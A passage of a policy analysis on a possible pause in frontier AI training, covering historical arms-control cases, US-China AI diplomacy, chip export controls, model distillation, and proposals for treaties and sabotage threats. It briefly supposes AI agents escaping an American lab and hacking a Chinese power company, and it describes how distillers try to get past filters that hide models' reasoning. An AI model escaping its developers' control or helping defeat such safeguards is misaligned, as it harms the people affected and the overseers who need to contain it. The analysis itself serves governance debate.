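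Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons program, especially after an anthrax leak killed at least 64 people in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979. They learned how large the program was only after the director of a Soviet laboratory defected to Britain in October 1989, almost 18 years after its expansion began. The program continued even after it was exposed. American and British leaders and officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev's government about it as many as fifteen times, and Gorbachev denied it existed although he knew about it. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it in 1992 and promised to end it, but left the officials who ran it in their jobs. In 2014 three Russian military laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

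American restraint probably didn't cause the Soviet expansion. The Soviets had begun their program in 1928, when no other country had one. But the United States did little to make its restraint believable, and until mid-1971 it used a double agent to pass Moscow false reports that the Americans were secretly continuing. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarizes a book that Leitenberg wrote with Raymond Zilinskas, suggests that the reports may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief. Leitenberg later concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials that the reports had not affected the Soviet decision. Either way, a treaty without inspections gave the United States no way to prove that it had stopped.

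Renouncing biological weapons unilaterally weakened the United States less than the size of the Soviet program suggests. The Soviets planned to drop their biological weapons from medium bombers, which could not reach any part of the United States except Alaska. The targets would have been in Europe and China, so America's allies carried much of the risk. Soviet scientists also spent years trying to make germs more dangerous through genetic engineering, yet the stockpile in 1990 still consisted of unmodified strains. An attack on the United States or its allies would have risked a nuclear response, whether or not the Americans had biological weapons. The United States hardly needed the weapons it gave up, but giving them up did not get the Soviets to stop their own program.

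### Ozone-depleting chemicals, 1978 to 1992

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978. Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans, but the European Community made only a modest cut. By the mid-1980s, growth in other uses had brought world production back to roughly its level before the warning.

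So the American ban delayed the damage by several years at most, but it cost consumers little because makers of deodorant and hairspray quickly found other propellants. It also made American producers fear that Washington would impose further rules that wouldn't apply to their foreign competitors, and in 1986 their main lobby group came out in favor of international limits.

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, industrial countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Poorer countries got ten extra years. Members had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty and, later, stop exporting CFCs to them. They also had to restrict trade in products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. China and India stayed out at first. Both expected many more of their people to buy refrigerators, and they objected to paying for a problem that richer countries had caused.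 In 1990 members agreed on a complete phase-out and a fund to cover poorer countries' extra costs. The fund would start with $160 million and grow to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The economist Scott Barrett explains this success in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). A country that keeps using CFCs still benefits when others stop, so countries are tempted to free-ride. Barrett argues that the trade restrictions removed this advantage by making it more costly to stay out as more countries joined.

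An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that giving up CFCs costs a country 10 and gives its own people protection worth 4. Joining the treaty then leaves it 6 worse off, so it would rather let others act. Now suppose that a country outside the treaty loses trade worth 12 times the members' share of the world market. If members make up 30 percent of the market, the country loses only 3.6 by staying out, so it doesn't join. Once they make up more than half, it loses more than 6 by staying out, so it joins. Each new member then gives the remaining countries more reason to follow.

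The Montreal Protocol took effect only after at least 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption had ratified it, so no country had to take the first step alone. That two-thirds share is past the tipping point of one-half in the example.

Some countries would need more than the threat of lost trade to join. If joining costs a poorer country 14 on balance and lost trade can cost it at most 12, it will stay out even if every other country joins. A payment of 4 lowers its cost of joining to 10, and it will then join once members make up more than five-sixths of the market.

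The threat also has to be believable, since refusing to trade hurts both sides. Barrett argues that members had a selfish reason to carry it out. Without trade restrictions, factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty and sold CFCs or refrigerators back to members, which would have undone the members' cuts.

The treaty also had an advantage that did not come from its design, which was that the United States had good reason to make the cuts whatever other countries did. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion.

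Breaches of the Montreal Protocol leave traces in the air, though scientists may take years to find the source. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012. A year later, others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The ozone layer changes over decades, so several years of cheating did limited harm.

### How closely these cases resemble frontier AI

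None of these three cases matches frontier AI on every point that matters for a pause.

| | Commercial value | Visibility of a breach | Speed of change | Could one breach be decisive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric nuclear tests | Almost none | Immediate, but preparations were hidden | Years | No, according to experts in 1961 |
| Biological weapons | Almost none | Poor; proof took almost 18 years | Years to decades | Unlikely against a nuclear power |
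| CFCs | Real, but with substitutes | Good, after some years | Decades | No |
| Frontier AI | Very large | Uncertain | Months | Possibly, if AI can speed up its own development |

The biggest difference between these cases and frontier AI is commercial value. Generals and weapons scientists fought the test ban, but nuclear explosions were not a consumer product. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, earned only a small part of its revenue from CFCs and could sell replacements. For Anthropic or OpenAI, frontier models are the main business. If they were told to stop training them, they could still sell their existing models, but they have no safer substitute that does the same job, as DuPont did.

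A secret training run would be easier to hide than an atmospheric nuclear explosion, since it releases nothing that a distant sensor can identify as training, but harder to hide than a germ laboratory if it needed tens of thousands of chips and the electricity to run them. However, researchers in an ordinary office can look for training methods that need less compute. This work resembles the Soviet biological weapons program, which could pass for civilian research. A joint pause with no way to verify compliance would repeat the main mistake of the 1972 convention.

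The nuclear moratorium is less reassuring than it first appears because AI develops faster. The United States stopped testing for almost three years, took another eight months to resume atmospheric tests, and still kept its overall advantage. American AI companies lead by perhaps six to eight months, and a one-sided pause would use up that lead in about nine to twelve months. If they needed eight months to restart after discovering a Chinese breach, they could easily lose their lead. They could probably restart much faster, because their data centers would still be running existing models, but only if they had kept their research teams together and their next training runs prepared. Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that governments could sign a framework convention on ozone in 1985 and leave binding limits until later because ozone depletion was slow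 and roughly linear. Finke thinks AI moves too fast for that, so an agreement would need restrictions from the first day.

Whether a single breach could be decisive depends on what AI can do at the time. In 1961 American military planners were confident that they could still destroy the Soviet Union, whatever it had learned from its new tests. A secret training run that produced a somewhat better programming assistant would likewise leave a country that had paused with time to respond, but one that produced AI able to improve itself quickly might not. Past cases of restraint are therefore a better guide to a pause before AI reaches that stage than to one during it.

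Barrett's argument applies best to smaller states that might gain by continuing to train models during a joint American and Chinese pause. The United States and China could deny those states advanced chips and access to the American and Chinese markets. They would have the same selfish reason to do so as the members of the Montreal Protocol, because training would otherwise move abroad. The argument applies less well to China. When China joined the protocol as a developing country, it had little to give up, and it received a ten-year grace period and foreign help with the costs. In AI it is the second-strongest power, and a threat to exclude it would give it further reason to build its own chips.

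The 1963 test ban could survive without China because China had not yet tested a bomb, while the countries in the treaty had tested hundreds. In AI today, France and the United Arab Emirates are closest to the position China was in then, and a short pause could probably survive without them. China is now closer to the Soviet Union's position, behind the United States but near enough that the United States would not keep pausing for long unless China joined.

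## What the Chinese government has said and agreed to

China has not agreed to pause AI training. Its leaders say AI must stay under human control, and its regulators check AI services before companies offer them to the public. In 2026, China also agreed with the United States to discuss AI risks and set up a channel for reporting incidents. None of these measures limits how powerful a model a Chinese company may train.

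### Official statements

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei published his first essay on pacing, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to the American calls for a slowdown. In the translation that Qi used, he said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hold back the global governance of AI. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported that Beijing had also likened the calls to a "Cold War playbook".

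In the remarks both outlets quote, Guo neither accepted nor rejected a joint slowdown. He was responding to an essay that also asked Washington to tighten chip controls on China, so his answer is weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to an offer to pause on equal terms.

At the White House on 24 September, President Xi Jinping urged that AI stay under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). When they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times (2026).

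That phrase could mean that an officer approves every military strike, that a company can always shut its models down, or that nobody trains a model too capable to control. The last would require a limit on training, and the published accounts of Xi's remarks do not suggest that he meant one.

Chinese officials tend to ask for safety talks and fewer American restrictions at the same time. On 13 November the foreign minister, Wang Yi, told American visitors in Beijing that the two countries should cooperate more on technology, including AI, and stop treating so many issues as matters of security and politics, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026). Chinese diplomats often use such language to criticize export controls.

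China's plans for international governance also combine safety with faster development. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters, and the government published a Global AI Governance Action Plan. The plan called for risk assessments and common safety standards, but also for more digital infrastructure and wider access to AI in developing countries, and it set no limit on training. The proposed organization might one day help run an agreement on training, but China proposed it partly to spread the technology.

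### Domestic rules and company promises

China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023. A company that offers the Chinese public a service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithms with the authorities. The rules also require AI-generated content to respect "core socialist values". They exempt companies and research institutes that develop models without offering them to the public in China, and they set no limit on compute or capability.

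The rules show that Beijing can make its AI companies submit to checks, which would help it enforce a pause if it wanted one. But checks before release, like the release delays discussed earlier, do not stop a company from developing a dangerous model internally.

Some Chinese companies have promised to go further. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu joined American and European companies in a voluntary commitment to define thresholds for severe risk. The signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed separate safety commitments in China. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published a framework for managing frontier risks, including the risk of losing control of a model.

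Outsiders can see little of what the companies have done to keep these promises. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave Zhipu and DeepSeek an F for safety, while Anthropic, the highest-rated company, got a C+. Those grades depend heavily on what each company publishes. The institute acknowledged that Chinese companies work under stricter government rules and different disclosure customs, so an F could partly reflect secrecy. But a foreign government would have little reason to trust a promise to stop from a company that published nothing about its safety work.

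### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In San Francisco in November 2023, the Chinese and US governments first agreed to hold official talks on AI, and their teams met in May 2024, according to Fudan University. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi revived the talks when Trump visited China in May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) said the two had agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Guo announced on 19 May that they had also agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

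The first round took place in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese news site UDN. Both men also run the two countries' trade talks, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the AI discussions as part of a round of those talks. At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) said the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

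The American and Chinese accounts of September match in substance but use different names for the dialogue. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" for AI (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese foreign ministry called it the China-US AI Dialogue. When asked about the name, the ministry said it "respects the US side's wording" but did not adopt it (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*).

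The American name is easy to misread because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, while the October 2025 call for a prohibition concerns only AI that would far surpass humans. The new dialogue covers the "risks and benefits" of the technology, and neither government has said a prohibition is on the agenda.

The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If AI agents escaped from an American laboratory and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might take this for a deliberate attack, and a quick call from Washington could explain what had happened. Christopher LaRoche raised a similar case in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reported.

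But the two governments had not said which incidents would require a call, or what each would have to tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same article, asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would answer at each end. During a joint pause, officials might use the channel to ask about a suspicious data center, but they would have no right to inspect the site and would have to take the other side's word.

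The two sides brought overlapping aims to the next round of talks. Bessent wanted to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The fullest Chinese agenda comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, in 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It lists three subjects:

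- **Definitions.** The two sides should agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of behavior mean that people have seriously lost control of a model.
- **Incident reports.** They should settle which incidents a country must report, how quickly, what information it must share, and what happens if it fails to do so.
- **Participation.** China should take a full part in discussions of AI governance, and more countries should have a voice.

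This is more demanding on incident reports than anything Bessent described, because it includes consequences for a country that stays silent. Yuyuan Tantian also says that people involved in the Chinese negotiations said specific questions were left until November because there wasn't enough time in September. But its account is not an official negotiating text, and Beijing could disown it.

In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggests that the US-China talks also cover what developers must do before they release a system. That would bring the talks closer to regulating companies, but a safety check before release would still leave companies free to train models.

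On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed at the Shenzhen meeting that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this. The Global Times account includes Xi's general remark about human control but does not mention a military agreement.

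The 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons was narrower, but both governments published it. Neither has explained how the new one would work or how anyone would monitor it, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. They would have to decide which actions are "major" and how much a human must do to count as involved. Even a precise version would not slow AI development, since a country could keep training stronger models while its officers approved each strike.

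The governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN, but no outcome seems to have been reported. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to deal with tariff cuts and their trade truce. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thinks Trump can approve the talks more easily because he is confident in the American lead. If so, an American pause without China that used up the lead could weaken American support for the talks it was meant to encourage.

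### Chinese scientists and the public

Some leading Chinese scientists have called for stricter limits than their government has. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety and agreed on several red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The signers included Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor. He and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, signed the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

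Xi wrote to Yao in June 2024 to praise his work, so Yao's views probably reach senior officials. That doesn't make them government policy, and the views of a few prominent signatories aren't enough to establish what most Chinese researchers think.

Other Chinese academics are more skeptical of a pause. In June 2026, five researchers at Fudan University argued that no state wants to restrict its own capabilities and that the technology would advance several generations before negotiations finished. They also warned that governments could use a pause led by companies as a weapon in their rivalry. A month earlier, in a discussion of Trump's visit to Beijing, their research center had called the long-term prospects for cooperation between the US and Chinese governments "promising" (Fudan University, 2026). The two positions are consistent, because discussing shared risks restricts a state much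 less than halting its own research.

The Chinese public seems enthusiastic about AI. In an online Ipsos survey in spring 2024, 83 percent of Chinese respondents said that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. The Chinese respondents were more urban, educated and prosperous than the country as a whole. The question was also about everyday products, and people who like those may still fear superintelligence. The result suggests only that the Chinese government faces less public pressure to slow down than the American government does.

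### Three explanations of Beijing's position

Many Chinese commentators believe American calls for a slowdown are meant to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, told Qi that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the slowdown a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming advantage. The experts thought that Amodei, who wants to slow down, and officials such as Johnson and Bessent, who don't, all want to contain China.

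Good evidence supports part of this. Amodei wants to preserve the American lead, tighten chip controls and stop Chinese companies from copying American models. Fudan University adds that Anthropic reportedly sent six engineers to the US National Security Agency to help it use the company's Mythos model and design offensive cyber operations. Anthropic's two best-known limits on military use rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but not foreign intelligence work. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder why a company that reportedly helps American intelligence is asking Chinese laboratories to stop.

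But if both slowing down and speeding up count as containment, no American policy could disprove the theory. Ma's prediction that no company would really slow down is too strong, since Anthropic says it delayed a training run by at least six weeks. The theory is also a weaker argument against a joint pause with inspections, which would stop American companies too. Beijing's best objection to a joint pause is that it would keep China behind the United States.

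Another explanation is that the Communist Party has its own reasons to fear AI that nobody can control. The Center for American Progress made this argument, based on the party's interest in staying in power. Xi's repeated remarks about human control support it, as does Yuyuan Tantian's interest in defining when people have lost control of a model. The party already regulates chatbot output, so it would be unlikely to welcome an AI that didn't follow its orders.

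This evidence is suggestive at best, since Beijing may fear uncontrolled AI but trust its own engineers to keep control. Its military may also have other priorities. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. Fear of losing control might therefore lead Beijing to support incident reports and human approval of military action long before it would accept limits on training.

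A third explanation is that Beijing uses the talks to gain time. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) suggests that Xi's approach to the May summit was meant to extend the trade truce and prevent new tariffs and export controls. In *Why Beijing isn’t taking the bait with Trump*, Hass (2026) argues that China is strengthening its long-term position instead of looking for breakthroughs with Trump. CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* describes Xi's longer-term approach as "strategic patience".

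These analyses concern the whole relationship, so they are only indirect evidence about the AI talks. Delay would help China if it kept foreign chips available while Huawei and other Chinese companies increased their own production. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because they are trying to develop domestic ones, though he thinks they are many years behind. If Beijing hoped the talks would hold off new restrictions, it was disappointed, because Washington tightened its rules on renting advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

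China also gains little from talks while both countries train at full speed, because American companies keep advancing too. But if the United States paused first and then negotiated, as Lifland suggests, China could catch up by prolonging the talks, whether or not it intended to join the pause.

All three explanations could be true at once. A government that feared losing control of AI, suspected American motives and wanted more time to build chips would probably act as Beijing has, welcoming talks and criticizing American slowdown plans without accepting limits on its own training. Washington could help distinguish between these motives by proposing measures that would constrain China, such as fixed deadlines for reporting incidents and penalties for missing them. If Beijing refused, that would suggest it mainly wants time, although it might also fear exposing military secrets. If it agreed,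 that would show it takes the danger seriously enough to accept obligations, but not whether it would stop training. The US government has not publicly offered a joint pause, so Beijing has not had to accept or refuse one.

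## Ways to slow a state that has not joined

If China refused to join a pause, the United States could try to slow it. It could cut off chips, guard what American companies know, organize other countries against those that stay out, or threaten sabotage. China would need nine to twelve months to catch up with a paused United States, and tighter control of chips and knowledge could probably add several more. Organized pressure and threats would work better against smaller countries than against China.

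### Chips and the machines that make them

Only a few companies can perform each step in making an advanced AI chip. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most of these chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them. TSMC needs ASML's machines to print the smallest circuits. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, which wants an international halt to superintelligence development, thinks outsiders would find this supply chain extremely hard to replicate.

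The United States restricts China's access to finished chips and the means to make them. Its controls on advanced chips date from October 2022. In December 2024 it revised its rules on chipmaking and added controls on high-bandwidth memory. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs says the aim is to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its chip industry.

The US has since loosened its rules on finished chips. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, began reviewing applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, according to BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Before that, it refused such applications by default. The US government takes a 25 percent fee on sales of these chips, and more powerful chips don't qualify, as the law firm Pillsbury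 explains.

The equipment controls have had the clearest effect. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that they have kept SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, at the "7-nanometer" generation of technology. Epoch AI expects TSMC to fit about twice as many transistors as SMIC into the same area through 2030. The memory controls were less effective at first because Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million stacks of foreign memory before the rules took effect. That was enough for one to two million Huawei AI chips, but Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

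Chinese chip production is unlikely to match American supply this decade. Epoch estimates that with only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output of computing power could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories could supply in 2028, it would reach about 11 percent. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100 chips in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

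During a one-sided pause, though, China's total compute matters more than its share, because American developers aren't training new frontier models. Epoch estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100-equivalents. On paper, that many chips could do the computation estimated for GPT-4's training in under seven hours. Export controls can limit how many experiments Chinese laboratories run and how quickly they improve their models, but can't prevent them from training large ones.

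Poor software also makes Huawei's chips harder to use. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them, Huawei sent engineers to help. They still couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips.

### Rented and smuggled chips

On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they could not import. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter needs a license if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This score is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Data centers that share work count as one.

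The rule also applies to chips already abroad if their owner later starts renting them to Chinese customers. Data centers that were already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, gives 750 H100s or H200s. Both figures can be right, since Nvidia's newer chips are more than twice as powerful. 750 H100s running at full speed would need about ten months to match GPT-4's training compute, so the limit allows small projects but not frontier training.

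Exporters now also need licenses to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to the list. Chip factories face stricter rules about whose designs they may make, which should make it harder for Huawei to use another proxy company at TSMC.

The rule has two large gaps. Chinese companies can still rent chips abroad for systems that recommend content, and they can still use data centers inside the United States, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). Washington could close the second gap during a pause, because US law covers those data centers. Closing the first would depend on foreign operators, who would have to make sure that a customer renting chips to recommend videos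 doesn't also train language models on them.

Before the rule, the Institute for Progress had forecast that rented data centers abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7 percent. At the institute's rate of 3.25 months per doubling of compute, losing a third of its compute would set a Chinese laboratory back about 1.9 months, or 2.4 months if it also lost the smuggled share. The real effect would probably be smaller, since BIS may approve some licenses and companies would replace some of the lost compute.

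Smuggling may supply more than that forecast suggests. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. Epoch is 90 percent confident that the number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Epoch's share is higher than the Institute for Progress's partly because Epoch leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

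Epoch combined two estimates. One scales up the public allegations, assuming that investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling. The other multiplies the number of gray-market sellers in China by the amount each sells. The medians were 530,000 and 700,000. Their agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent.

Better enforcement could still help, because some of the alleged smuggling schemes are very large. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. But the United States has to catch smugglers before the chips reach China, because Chinese law doesn't forbid reselling them.

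### Copying, theft and publication

Chip controls slow a follower's own research, but to slow its learning from the leader, American companies have to make their models harder to copy. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning, use automatic filters to flag attempts to extract it, and check any reasoning that customers send back to the model. Anthropic says these defenses cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent, as ChinaTalk reports.

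Both companies measured their own defenses. Anthropic can count only the copying it detects, and OpenAI's testers may not be as persistent as a competitor with thousands of fake accounts. A 99 percent cut could also leave enough data to be useful. One percent of the 180 million messages Anthropic reported in September is 1.8 million. If those were as long as MiniMax's, they would contain about 14 billion tokens, more than three times what Epoch thinks is enough to distill DeepSeek's R1.

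Those tokens would be less valuable without the model's reasoning, but hiding the reasoning does not fully protect it. ChinaTalk cites research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved greatly after training on these reconstructions. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards.

Distillers have adapted quickly before. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected its efforts within 24 hours, according to Anthropic. But defenses can push a distiller toward an older model. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Zhipu first tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's most advanced model, Fable, but switched to Opus 4.6 after finding Fable's defenses too hard to get through. If this happened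 generally, Chinese labs would be copying models several months old.

A pause would make this kind of defense less useful, because even the newest American models would be several months old. A government could go further and limit who may use them. The Trump administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models in 2026, according to the American Action Forum. Under a longer ban, American companies would lose foreign customers while they had no new models to sell.

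Filters do not prevent theft of the model itself. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. A company can make the file harder to steal by keeping few copies, limiting which employees can reach them, and capping how fast data can leave the building. At one megabyte per second, copying the file out would take over 11 days, which would give guards time to notice. Spies could avoid the cap by carrying a disk out of the building or recruiting an employee.

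A theft would do more lasting harm during a pause, because American developers could not regain their lead until the pause ended. Improving security before a pause is therefore at least as important as blocking distillation. Export law can help only with transfers that someone would ask permission for. The November rule removed even that control by ending the license requirement for exporting the parameters of advanced models, a requirement Washington had never enforced.

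Restricting publication would slow the spread of methods, but it would also slow American researchers, who learn from the same papers. Limits on open-weight releases would affect only future models, because no government can recall a model that people have already downloaded. These limits would do little to slow China, which already makes the best open-weight models. They would slow other countries more, but only if China imposed them too.

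Gan's equation gives a rough estimate of how much time these measures could gain. The first row of the table is Gan's own result, and the other rows use different values for the follower's compute or for how fast it learns from the leader.

| What changes for the follower | Months to catch up with a halted leader |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 |
| It loses a third of its compute | 13 |
| It learns from the leader half as fast | 15 |
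| It learns nothing from the leader | 20 |
| It learns nothing and loses a third of its compute | 23 |

Stopping China from learning from American companies therefore looks more valuable than taking away its rented chips. But distillation is only one way to follow quickly, so blocking it would not be enough to stop fast following. A realistic combination of better security and stricter chip controls might add two to four months if Gan's assumptions are right. The gain would be smaller for a follower that already does more of its own research.

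### Rules for countries outside an agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) has the most detailed plan for dealing with countries that refuse to join. It argues that an agreement to stop dangerous AI research can work without every country, provided that its members control the supply of chips. Its draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of the estimated training compute of GPT-4.

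Members would refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to countries outside the treaty, whose existing chips would wear out or become obsolete. "Do-not-assist" rules would forbid members' citizens and companies to fund, host, teach or equip banned research anywhere in the world. A researcher who moved to a country outside the treaty to continue such work would risk arrest. Members would also pay former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive for others to hire.

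Countries that joined could use members' data centers for approved purposes, under supervision, and poorer members would get technical and financial help. Countries that stayed out could face sanctions, visa bans and bans on importing their AI services, which resemble the trade measures of the Montreal Protocol. If any country, including a member, seemed to be moving toward superintelligence, the others could respond with sanctions, then cyberattacks, and finally the seizure or destruction of its hardware.

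This would probably restrain most countries. A government with a few thousand imported chips and no way to make more could not train a frontier model in a reasonable time. But the MIRI team's historical examples include North Korea, which built nuclear weapons and has kept them despite severe sanctions, and Iran, whose nuclear program has survived repeated sabotage. The team also admits that better algorithms could eventually make up for a shortage of chips, though it thinks a country with little compute would need many years.

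Scher and colleagues at MIRI do not claim that the plan would work without China. In their plan, the United States and China would lead the coalition, and they say that an American pause alone might gain around six months. Their strongest claim about chips is that countries outside the coalition could hardly make state-of-the-art ones, but this assumes that China is a member.

Most of the plan's measures weaken if China stays out. China already has many advanced AI chips and makes more every year. Do-not-assist rules could stop Americans from working for DeepSeek or Alibaba, but those companies mostly employ Chinese researchers. Supervised compute in foreign data centers would attract a small country more than one with its own AI industry. Sanctions would bring retaliation, and China could sell its chips and models to other countries that had not joined. The remaining measures are close to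 the export controls the United States already has, which can delay China but not stop it.

### Threats of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different form of pressure, the threat of sabotage. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that no great power would let a rival use AI to gain complete military superiority, so each would sabotage any rival project that came close. Expecting this, none of them would try. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

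In their account, a state would begin with spying and could then secretly sabotage a rival's training runs. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the power supply or cooling of the rival's data centers or, as a last resort, bomb the data centers. To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to make clear in advance what would provoke an attack, and to build data centers far from cities.

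If the United States paused, it could adapt this idea by warning Beijing that it would sabotage any Chinese training run above a stated limit. That would be harder than deterring a sudden bid for dominance, because Chinese companies are already training frontier models and would have to stop.

The first difficulty is detecting the training. Satellite images can show a large data center, but not whether the chips inside are training a new model or serving customers. Spies might find out, but they could also be wrong, and attacking a data center that was running hospitals' software would badly damage the attacker's case. A laboratory might also make its most dangerous advance through a better algorithm, which leaves few signs visible from outside.

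Sabotage might also achieve little. Laboratories save copies of a model as they train it, so a spoiled run can restart from the last good copy. Destroying chips would cause a longer delay, especially if China could not import replacements, but it would be much more likely to start a war with a nuclear power. China could also strike back at American data centers, which are more numerous than its own and more important to the American economy than China's are to the Chinese economy.

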